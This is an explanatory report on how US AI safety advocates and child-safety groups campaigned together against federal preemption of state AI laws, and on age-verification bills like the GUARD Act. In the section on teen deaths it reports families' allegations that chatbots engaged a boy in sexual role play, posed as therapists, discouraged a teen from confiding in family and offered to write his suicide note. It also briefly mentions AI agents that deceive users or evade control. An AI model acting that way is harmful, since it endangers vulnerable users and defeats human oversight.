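# Alliances between AI safety advocates and child-safety groups, and what they mean for relations with civil-liberties groups

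## Who are the three groups, and what are they arguing about?

Since 2025, people who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence because it might cause a catastrophe have campaigned alongside groups that protect children online. The partners, who are mostly American, press state legislatures to pass AI laws and fight proposals in Congress to override those laws. Some of the child-safety partners also want AI companies to check users' ages or identities, or to scan what users write. Many organisations that defend privacy and free expression oppose such measures, and some of them have been allies of AI safety advocates in the past.

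### AI safety advocates

AI safety advocates want rules on AI mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as people losing control of very capable systems, and criminals or states using AI to build weapons.

Some AI safety advocates work as lobbyists. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says on its *Action Fund Team* page that its purpose is to secure the benefits of AI while minimising its "global-scale risks". Its executive director, Varun Krovi, was once a chief of staff on Capitol Hill.

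Encode began as a youth movement. According to the group, Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020, while she was in high school. It grew through student chapters and now also has a Washington operation. Encode credits its co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, with leading successful efforts to defeat federal limits on state AI laws. The podcast interviewer Qureshi describes the coalition around Encode as family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers.

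Brendan Steinhauser, a former campaign strategist, is chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that argues for a cautious approach to the technology. His colleague Peyton Hornberger told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that critics of AI have "two big buckets" of concerns: acute harms, and existential or long-term risks. She put children's online safety in the first bucket and said it was behind a wave of state legislation. That partly explains why advocates worried about existential or long-term risks would look for partners among people concerned with acute harms, which voters and legislators already care about.

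### Child-safety groups

Child-safety groups campaign to protect minors online, but they disagree about what minors most need protecting from. Fairplay, which has campaigned for over 25 years against companies that market to children, belongs to the wing that wants to reform product design. It takes no corporate donations (Fairplay, *Our Mission*). Its director, Josh Golin, told senators in written testimony that many of the worst problems children face online follow directly from design choices that companies make for profit (*Testimony of Josh Golin*, 2023).

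The remedy that follows from this view is a duty of care, which legally requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to users. Fairplay's Monahan presents the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that includes such a duty, as a way to move responsibility from families to technology companies. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but it died in the House.

Parents know Common Sense Media better for its reviews of films, games and apps than for its lobbying. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, put its audience at more than 150 million parents and educators. Many of the figures in the chatbot debate come from its surveys.

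The socially conservative wing includes the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against pornography and sexual abuse. These groups tend to focus more on what children see and whom they meet online than on how a company builds its product.

The two wings do work together. Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the consumer group Public Citizen supported a set of recommendations that Axios obtained, as did the Family Policy Alliance and American Compass, a conservative think tank. According to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions*, the coalition wanted a private right of action, meaning that families could sue a company themselves without waiting for a regulator. It also wanted companies to offer human-like chatbots only to adults and to enforce the limit with "reasonable" age verification, so design reformers as well as conservatives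 have asked for age checks.

### Digital-rights groups

Digital-rights groups are civil-liberties organisations that work on privacy and free expression online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is one of the best known. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) works mainly on how companies and governments handle personal data.

EFF opposes age verification in any form because it believes every method creates new risks to privacy, security and expression. It worries that hackers could steal identity documents and that companies could tie private conversations to real names. It also expects age checks to drive away people who have reason to hide who they are, such as dissidents, undocumented immigrants and survivors of abuse. It argues that teenagers, too, have an interest in reading and asking questions without an adult's permission. EFF accepts that there are legitimate concerns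 about transparency and accountability in AI, and it does not oppose regulation in general. It asks lawmakers to pass a comprehensive privacy law instead of requiring age checks.

Other privacy groups have worked more closely with the child-safety campaigners. The Center for Digital Democracy, which works on commercial data collection, signed Fairplay's *Groups Ask Congressional Leaders to Act to Protect Kids Online* (2022) alongside paediatricians, psychologists and a foundation named after a teenager who died. Rules on how companies treat children can look like privacy protection to a group that mainly objects to how much data companies collect, but a group more worried about who may speak and read online has reason to examine more closely how the rules work.

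Relations between digital-rights groups and AI safety advocates have at times been warm. The Electronic Frontier Alliance, a network of local groups that EFF coordinates, said it was "especially proud" to have chapters of Encode Justice (now Encode) among its allies. According to EFF's site, Encode Justice had over 1,000 student members, whose concerns included algorithmic bias, misinformation and the erosion of democracy. Digital-rights groups share at least some of those concerns.

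### How chatbots became a child-safety matter

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people design or use to simulate a friend, a partner or a confidant. Character.AI, a platform whose users talk with invented or real-life characters, is designed for this. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, but some people use it as a companion. Each bill on companion chatbots defines them differently, and much depends on whether the definition includes ChatGPT.

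Teenagers took up these products quickly. Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about one in three relied on one for social interaction or relationships (cited in Keesing and Sunderland, *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, 2025). Two deaths led advocates to campaign on the issue.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had engaged her son in sexual role play and presented themselves as romantic partners and licensed psychotherapists. When he wrote about suicide, she said, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to a person. Her testimony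 is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the official hearing record.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), his father described how ChatGPT, which Adam first used for homework, became a confidant and then a "suicide coach". By the family's count, the chatbot mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. It discouraged him from letting his family see his distress and offered to write his suicide note. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

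These are the families' accounts, and the companies have not accepted them. OpenAI replied in court that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and several others on undisclosed terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). By then Character.AI had announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats and sort its users by age.

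The cases had a political effect before the courts decided them. Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe appeared before the Senate subcommittee on 16 September 2025. Its Republican chair, Josh Hawley, accused the companies of putting profit before children. The senior Democrat, Richard Durbin, called protecting children online one of the few issues that united the full committee. The parents' demands went beyond chatbots for children. Doe asked for safety testing and independent certification of AI products before release, and Raine complained that OpenAI had squeezed months of testing into one week to beat Google to market. AI safety advocates had been making much the same complaint about the same companies, though they were worried about other dangers.

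In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026).

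Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI advertised its product as safe when it was harmful, particularly to children (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The same complaints also raise a fear held by AI safety advocates, that "rogue" AI agents (programs that act on a computer with some independence) could commit computer crimes or deceive their users. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of such agents.

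### Checking ages and scanning messages

The attorneys general also fault OpenAI for collecting children's data without taking proper steps to find out which users are children. Four terms recur in arguments about how a company might identify those users and what it should watch for.

- Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range. The weakest form is self-declaration, where the user types in a birth date or ticks a box.
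- Age verification is age assurance that relies on evidence, such as a government ID, a bank record or a digital credential.
- Age estimation infers a likely age from a face, a voice or behaviour, with a margin of error.
- Content scanning is the automated checking of users' messages, files or chats for prohibited or dangerous material.

Campaigners and journalists often use these terms loosely. EFF, for example, uses "age verification" for face scans and behaviour analysis as well as ID checks. So when a coalition asks for "reasonable" age verification, it may be unclear whether adults would have to show ID. Some kind of check on adults is hard to avoid, though, because a service that must keep minors out has to sort all its users by age.

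Content scanning already happens. Matthew Raine testified that OpenAI's systems flagged messages like his son's for self-harm, and that the company told neither parents nor the authorities. A bereaved parent would fault the company for not reporting the messages. A privacy advocate would ask who else reads a conversation after a system flags it, and how often the system is wrong.

### Preemption

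Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. Here it refers to federal bills or orders that would block or void state AI laws.

In 2025 the Texas legislature passed a law to protect children in connection with AI. Soon afterwards state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican, learned that the US House of Representatives had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill. She told Woolf that the moratorium would undo the new law and that Texas legislators would not meet again for two years. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

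The idea has come back in narrower forms. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that their draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The override would apply to state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That scope matters to the alliance because it could void the state rules that AI safety advocates care about most while leaving many rules on children's chatbots in place.

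Supporters of preemption argue that one national rule is better than fifty. The Office of Rep. Guthrie (2026), promoting a House package on children's safety that covers chatbots, promised a "robust national standard" in place of a "state-by-state patchwork of laws". The argument has some force, since a company that serves the whole country must otherwise follow every state's definition of a chatbot and a child. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology firms were also working at the state level, trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

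### A three-way pattern

All three groups may oppose federal preemption of state laws. A child-safety group wants to keep state chatbot laws, an AI safety group wants to keep state rules on the most powerful models, and a digital-rights group may worry about losing state privacy laws. They can work together to defend states' power to pass laws even if they disagree about how states should use it.

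A chatbot bill can divide the three groups. Child-safety groups may support it, and AI safety advocates may join them, either because the bill would hold AI companies responsible for their products or because a partner asked. A digital-rights group may oppose the same bill because of its age checks, even if it shares the worry about chatbots. For example, EFF has campaigned against the GUARD Act, Hawley's bill to bar minors from AI companions.

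Age checks could become a wedge issue for AI safety advocates, meaning one that turns possible allies against each other. These advocates have little stake in age checks because loss of control and AI-aided weapons have little to do with a chatbot user's age. An AI safety group can oppose preemption alongside Fairplay without committing itself to age checks, but endorsing a bill that contains them does commit it, unless it states its reservations when it signs.

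## How did AI safety advocates and child-safety groups come to campaign together?

AI safety advocates and child-safety groups began campaigning together because state AI laws were under threat. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on such laws into the budget bill, and most of the partners' joint work since then has been against federal preemption of state laws.

### The moratorium of 2025

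On 21 May 2025 Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led 77 organisations in a letter to congressional leaders. Of the four, only Encode came from the AI safety side. The passages quoted in the announcement (Common Sense Media, 2025) focus mainly on protecting children and do not mention catastrophe. The signatories said the moratorium would stop states from legislating on "hyper-sexualized AI companions", recommendation algorithms and protections for whistleblowers. AI safety advocates care a good deal about whistleblowers because outsiders have few other ways to learn what goes wrong inside an AI company.

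By 28 June the letter had more than 140 signatories, according to Encode AI (2025). Meanwhile, more than 60,000 people had signed a petition that Common Sense Media coordinated with the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and several consumer organisations (Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025)). Others opposed the moratorium for their own reasons. Civil-rights and consumer groups sent senators a separate letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). The opponents also included 260 state legislators and 40 state attorneys general, according to Public Citizen's *Bipartisan Opposition to Cruz's AI Moratorium Gains Momentum*.

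At the end of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican and a sponsor of the Kids Online Safety Act, nearly saved the moratorium. She and Senator Ted Cruz, its chief advocate, agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt state laws on child safety and the use of artists' likenesses. She reportedly hoped that Cruz would help advance her bill in return.

That night the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that the exemption might not work. A state would have had to show that its law put no "undue" or "disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company could have challenged a law on children's chatbots by arguing that it burdened the chatbot. On Monday 30 June more than 130 groups made this point in a letter to the Senate. MacKenzie publicised the letter for ARI in *Coalition of Kids Safety, Civil Society Groups Urge Congress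 to Block Moratorium*, and offered to put reporters in touch with "parent survivors". Meanwhile, the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis were reportedly phoning Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal that evening. Cruz then endorsed the amendment to strike the moratorium, and the amendment passed 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the source for much of this account, credited Encode, ARI and LawAI with helping to change Blackburn's mind. But it described the result as a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept a moratorium that exempted laws protecting children and artists, and the article said that one blocking only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. That can't be tested, but it is supported by the fact that Blackburn changed her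 position when she learned that children's laws were in danger.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption next tried to attach it to the defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. Republican leaders gave up the attempt around the start of December 2025. Within hours, campaigners heard that President Trump was considering an executive order instead.

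On 5 December 2025, 22 groups asked President Trump to leave state AI laws alone. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research organisation, published their letter, *Mr. President, It's Time to Put Kids First in AI Policy* (2025). Encode, an AI safety group, signed it alongside Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The signatories called themselves "a coalition of child safety advocates" and listed their achievements, including briefs in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. Many digital-rights groups regard that ruling as a defeat. The letter shows how an AI safety group can end up signing a statement that celebrates a partner's cause, but Encode's signature does not show that it supports age verification, because the letter's only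 request was about state AI laws.

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). It also called for a federal AI framework that would preempt state laws, with child safety among the exceptions, according to the Utah public radio station KUER (2026).

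The exception could have split the coalition, since a group that cared only about children's laws now had less reason to defend the rest. Many stayed. On 4 February 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Institute for Family Studies headed a letter urging the Senate not to preempt state AI laws broadly. Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI signed, as did Fairplay, Common Sense Media and several foundations that bereaved parents had set up in their children's names. (The Future of Life Institute, or FLI, is a non-profit that has warned about extreme risks from technology since 2014.)

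The signatories compared preemption to Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what users post. They argued that Section 230 had left injured families with no recourse, and that similar immunity for AI companies would repeat the mistake "at a far larger scale". The comparison suits both AI safety advocates and child-safety groups, but it is unlikely to win over EFF, which has long defended Section 230 as a protection for ordinary people's speech.

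### Utah's HB 286

A bill in Utah soon tested how much protection the child-safety exception gave. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, for the 2026 session. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* described it as the work of "AI experts and child safety groups". The bill mostly followed California's SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, but unlike SB 53 it applied the same method to child safety. The amended text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), contained two parallel sets of duties.

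| | Catastrophic risk | Child safety |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a plan | Developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million | The same developers, if they run a chatbot that minors are likely to use and that has at least a million monthly users |
| What the plan must address | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys over $1 billion of property, because a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed serious crimes without human oversight or evaded control | Chatbot behaviour that would count as intentional or reckless in a human and that kills, injures or severely distresses a minor |
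| What the developer must publish before release | Summaries of its risk assessments for each new frontier model, meaning one above the computing threshold | Summaries of its risk assessments for each new model in the chatbot |
| What it must report to the state | Serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally | Incidents involving minors within 15 days |

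A developer that broke these rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The bill would have barred retaliation against employees who reported dangers. Developers would have had to explain how they used outside assessors, but no outsider would have had to approve their plans. The bill let companies choose their own safeguards for children and did not require them to check ages, so AI safety advocates could support it without taking a side on age verification.

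A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda" (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)). A source told Axios that officials had already spoken to Fiefia several times without offering any changes that would satisfy them (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, told reporters that the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them.

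The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the administration was opposing a bill framed around child safety even though it had hinted in its own order that it would spare such laws. Supporters of the bill emphasized this contradiction. ARI called HB 286 a "Kids AI Safety Bill" in the headline of its response, a selective description because half of the bill dealt with catastrophes. ARI's president, the former congressman Brad Carson, accused the White House of paying "lip service" to protecting children (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Pressures Utah to Drop Kids AI Safety Bill*).

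The bill failed despite local objections to federal intervention. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said it was "preposterous" for Washington to tell Utah to back off. Fifty Republican state lawmakers from around the country wrote to Trump in protest, and campaigners in Utah put up billboards against David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. Fiefia told NPR that the bill never reached a vote, presumably meaning a floor vote (NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)). Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said by early March that the bill was "unfortunately dead" and blamed the confusion the memo had caused (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)).

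The administration seems to have wanted states to stop legislating on AI in general. A broader AI bill backed by Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, stalled in the same week as HB 286 after the speaker of the state House sided with the White House. The catastrophe provisions in HB 286 may therefore not be what sank its children's provisions, even though the bill copied most of the California law that Sacks had criticised. Either way, adding child protection to a bill on the most capable models won it support in Utah but did not win over the administration.

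### The letter to Representative Trahan

In May 2026 the alliance opposed one of its supporters in Congress, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had helped to fight the moratorium. She was negotiating with Jay Obernolte on a bill to preempt some state AI laws, and 47 organisations asked her on 21 May to leave the talks. The first signatory was the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies.

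Only two of the 47 signatories, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, are clearly AI safety groups. About half focus on children, parents or sexual exploitation, and the rest include a teachers' union, Greenpeace and a society of composers. Their argument to Trahan reflected that mix. They said preemption could threaten a Massachusetts law against deepfake pornography, the governor's new bill on social media, and other states' "Kids Code" laws on the design of online services, and they did not mention catastrophic risk. The California and New York laws at issue in the talks appear only in the headline of a news story cited in a footnote.

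Yet those laws were the most at risk. The FRONTIER Act, the bill that came out of the talks, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would leave protections for minors in place, Broadband Breakfast reported. The child-safety groups still had reason for distrust, because they wrote before the bill's text was public and had seen an exemption for children fail a year earlier.

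This letter had an unusual mix of signatories. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Digital Childhood Institute had both signed the December letter celebrating the Supreme Court's ruling on age verification. They now signed alongside Oakland Privacy, a Californian group that opposes surveillance, and Demand Progress, which has campaigned against government spying and internet censorship. All four could sign because the letter asked only that Congress leave state law alone, not for age checks or content scanning. EFF and EPIC did not sign, though EPIC has separately contested each federal move towards preemption since the executive order.

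The signatories also pressured Trahan personally, reminding her of her "deep, trusted relationships with survivor parents" and warning that a deal would permanently damage her record. She went ahead anyway, but by 19 November she was calling for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones standing. That is close to the federal baseline the groups had said they would accept. Their letter may have helped, but so may the midterm elections, which gave her party control of the House from January.

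In September, groups on the child-safety side supported AI safety advocates in turn. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations told the Senate in a letter that the most advanced AI systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and for Congress to let states go further. Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies signed, as did two groups with roots in digital rights, Demand Progress Action and Public Knowledge. The letter mentioned chatbot rules for children only in a list of other measures that deserved attention. Fairplay and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation did not sign, so AI safety advocates can expect narrower support in return than they have given.

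### What each partner brings

Child-safety groups mainly bring public support to the alliance. In a poll by the Institute for Family Studies, 89% of Trump voters and 95% of Harris voters wanted Congress to put child safety ahead of the technology industry's growth, according to Transformer's *The White House's risky war on the Utah AI bill*. The institute campaigns on the issue and framed the choice in favor of child safety, but these biases probably don't fully explain the agreement between the parties' voters. By contrast, the Seismic Foundation, which markets AI safety to the public, found that people ranked existential risk lowest among their possible concerns about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026)).

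Child-safety groups also bring witnesses. A parent can tell a senator what a chatbot wrote to a child, while people warning about loss of control mostly have to describe experiments, near misses and forecasts. In the week of the December letter, bereaved parents projected messages against preemption at the National Gallery in Washington. The socially conservative groups also have standing with Republicans, whom a youth movement like Encode or a Californian research institute would struggle to reach alone.

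AI safety groups supply technical and legal knowledge. LawAI took a weekend to find the flaw in the exemption for children's laws, in a text that Blackburn had already accepted. In Utah, the detailed definitions of frontier models and critical incidents came from ideas similar to those behind California's law. FLI has also applied its expertise to problems closer to its partners' concerns. In March 2026, DeSantis directed Florida agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI (Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*).

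The partners also share sponsors in Congress. On 29 September 2025, 13 days after the hearing at which Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems for tests of weaponisation and loss of control before release or face penalties. The two senators also sponsor the GUARD Act on AI companions.

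Both bills rest on the belief that companies release products before they know them to be safe, and that nobody should rely on their assurances. Senators who came to that view through social media readily extend it to weapons or loss of control. The alliance probably has a more practical cause too, which is that few Republicans will oppose the White House on AI, so anyone who wants a bipartisan bill, whether about chatbots or bioweapons, ends up working with the same few legislators. Those legislators therefore have great influence over the alliance. Blackburn nearly traded away the state laws that AI safety advocates wanted, and Trahan, a trusted ally of bereaved parents, negotiated over those laws a year later.

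### Who pays

AI safety groups have access to more money than most charities for bereaved parents could raise. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety over the past decade. At first most of that money went towards persuading elite institutions, but more of it now goes towards persuading the public.

In February 2026 FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign on which it said it "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). One advertisement praised the hands that built America. Another asked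 whether children would still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that had shaped their parents, and its narrator said that machines could not raise children (Combs, in *'Protect what's human'*). The campaign emphasised these themes over FLI's best-known fear, that superintelligent AI could escape human control. Garcia endorsed the campaign.

FLI has also paid to bring the groups together. In January it invited about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics and trade unionists (Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026)). Two months later it published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Signatories included the Institute for Family Studies, the parents' group Parents RISE! and Pause AI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Much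 of FLI's wealth appears to come from a 2021 donation by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts the donation at $665.8 million, though a wiki is weak evidence for the exact figure.

Less is known about who funds the Alliance for a Better Future, which social conservatives launched on 23 March 2026. Its co-founder Brad Littlejohn says it grew out of a Signal group chat that conservatives had set up to fight the 2025 moratorium (Littlejohn, in *Fighting for a Better Future*). In September 2025 the chat's members settled on the slogan "no preemption without protection", which leaves room to accept preemption in exchange for protections, the kind of deal Congress took up in 2026. They also wanted states to restrict AI companions by age. The Alliance's agenda goes beyond children to jobs and national security, and in its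 launch video it asks whether people will control AI or AI will control people, a concern it shares with AI safety groups.

The Alliance's policy council draws on nine organisations, including the Family Policy Alliance, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Institute for Family Studies. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* also listed the Heritage Foundation, but The Daily Signal's *Pro-Family Tech Coalition Launches to Protect Kids From AI Threats* (2026) carries a correction saying that Heritage is not a member. The Alliance planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in 2026. Neither report names a donor, and without a donor list outsiders cannot tell whether the money comes from conservative philanthropists, AI safety donors or somebody else.

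The AI safety side also has gaps in its donor disclosure. Carson, ARI's president, helps to lead Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and had more than $50 million in hand in April 2026. Its only disclosed donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million, and election law does not require it to name the others (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* contrasts this with Leading the Future, the industry-backed political committee that campaigns against strict AI rules, which discloses all its donors but also funds a non-profit that almost certainly has undisclosed ones. Secrecy is especially damaging for people who demand transparency from AI companies, and it leaves them less able to answer the charge that they are working for Anthropic.

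## What would the chatbot bills require, and which AI safety groups have backed them?

A group's position on the chatbot bills shows how far it has followed its partners more clearly than a letter on preemption does. The most demanding of these bills is the GUARD Act (Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it on 28 October 2025, six weeks after Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified.

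### The GUARD Act and its amendment

Hawley replaced the bill's whole text before the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on it on 30 April 2026. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), contains both versions.

| | October 2025 text | April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Anyone who owns, operates or makes available a chatbot to people in the United States | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers |
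| Whose age they must check | Every user of a chatbot | Every user of an AI companion |
| Acceptable checks | Government ID, or another commercially reasonable method that is reliable and accurate | Government ID or other documented identification; age information from a bank, operating system or app store that has seen such identification; or another commercially reasonable method |
| What minors may not use | AI companions | AI companions, more narrowly defined |
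| Notices to all users | That the chatbot is not human, at the start and every 30 minutes; that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services | The same, without the 30-minute rule |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

Both versions define a chatbot as a service that accepts open-ended input and generates responses its developer has not fully determined in advance. Both exempt a service that gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot respond on topics outside a narrow purpose. The bill does not define "contextualized replies".

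The age check would work the same way under either text, with one exception. On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, a company would have to freeze every existing account and restore each one only after checking the user's age. New users would go through the check when they signed up, and the company would have to repeat it periodically. A company could not simply ask for a birth date, or assume that someone was an adult because they shared a device or an internet address with one. The October text would also have made each user pass every method in the company's process, such as both an ID check and a face scan if the company used both, but Hawley's amendment dropped that rule.

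EFF objects that the methods in the amended bill are still tied to a user's real-world identity. This is true of the methods the bill names, but the last item on its list allows any commercially reasonable method that can determine "with reasonable certainty" whether someone is an adult. A face scan that doesn't collect the user's name might qualify. The courts or the attorney general, who could write rules under the bill, would have to decide.

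Companies would have to collect as little data as possible for age checks, encrypt it when they sent it, and never sell or share it. They could keep it for as long as they reasonably needed to verify a user's age or "maintain compliance" with the law. A cautious company might read "maintain compliance" as permission to keep records for years, since it could need them to prove it had done the checks.

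The definition of an AI companion changed most. In October it meant a chatbot that gives human-like responses and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, therapy or other interpersonal or emotional interaction. Under the April text, a chatbot counts as an AI companion only if it simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user in one of two ways. It can persistently suggest affection for the user or engage in exchanges in which the user makes emotional disclosures, or it can keep up a persona while presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. Character.AI's role-playing characters would easily fit either definition.

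A company that broke the rules on age checks, notices or companions would face a civil fine for each violation. If a court counted every unchecked account as a violation, the total could be very large. The US attorney general could seek these fines, while state attorneys general could only ask a court to order a company to comply.

The bill also creates two crimes that apply to all chatbots. Under the amended text, a company commits a crime if it offers a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves, injure themselves or commit violence. The October version of the offence on suicide and violence covered users of any age. The amended crimes give providers of general assistants some reason to find out which users are minors, even where the bill does not require them to check.

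Two other clauses matter to AI safety advocates. Both versions of the bill keep state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users, so a group could endorse it without weakening its case against preemption. But the amended text bars the attorney general from using the Act to regulate the development, deployment or general operation of AI beyond the duties it lists, so the Act could not serve as a route to rules on the most capable models.

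The committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, and Representatives Blake Moore (Republican, Utah) and Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) introduced a House version the same day. The bill was still waiting for a full Senate vote at the end of June, and there is no sign that it has had one since. In November the Senate was considering a different child-safety measure by Hawley and Durbin as part of the defence bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that this measure would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue online platforms. If Congress does not pass the GUARD Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

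### A 16-year-old asks about algebra

In the week of the committee vote, EFF warned that the bill could stop a high school student from asking a homework tool about algebra. It reasoned that modern chatbots are built to be conversational, so a homework helper might say "good question" before explaining a problem, which a court might treat as facilitating interpersonal interaction. EFF argued that companies facing large fines under a vague definition would then block minors rather than contest that reading.

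Under the October text, a program that could discuss only maths would probably have been exempt. A general assistant such as ChatGPT would not have been, so its provider would have had to check a 16-year-old's age before she could ask it an algebra question. If she turned out to be a minor, the provider could still have let her use the assistant unless it was an AI companion.

So EFF overstated the bill when it first wrote that it would prohibit minors from using AI tools. But EFF was correct that everyone, including adults, would have faced an age check to use an ordinary chatbot. Its worry about the definition was also reasonable, because a cautious lawyer could apply the words "facilitate the simulation of interpersonal or emotional interaction" to almost any friendly software.

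The age check alone could also have shut the student out of a tool that the bill allowed her to use. A company could not have reopened her account until she supplied age data it could verify, and a 16-year-old without a passport or driving licence might have struggled to do that.

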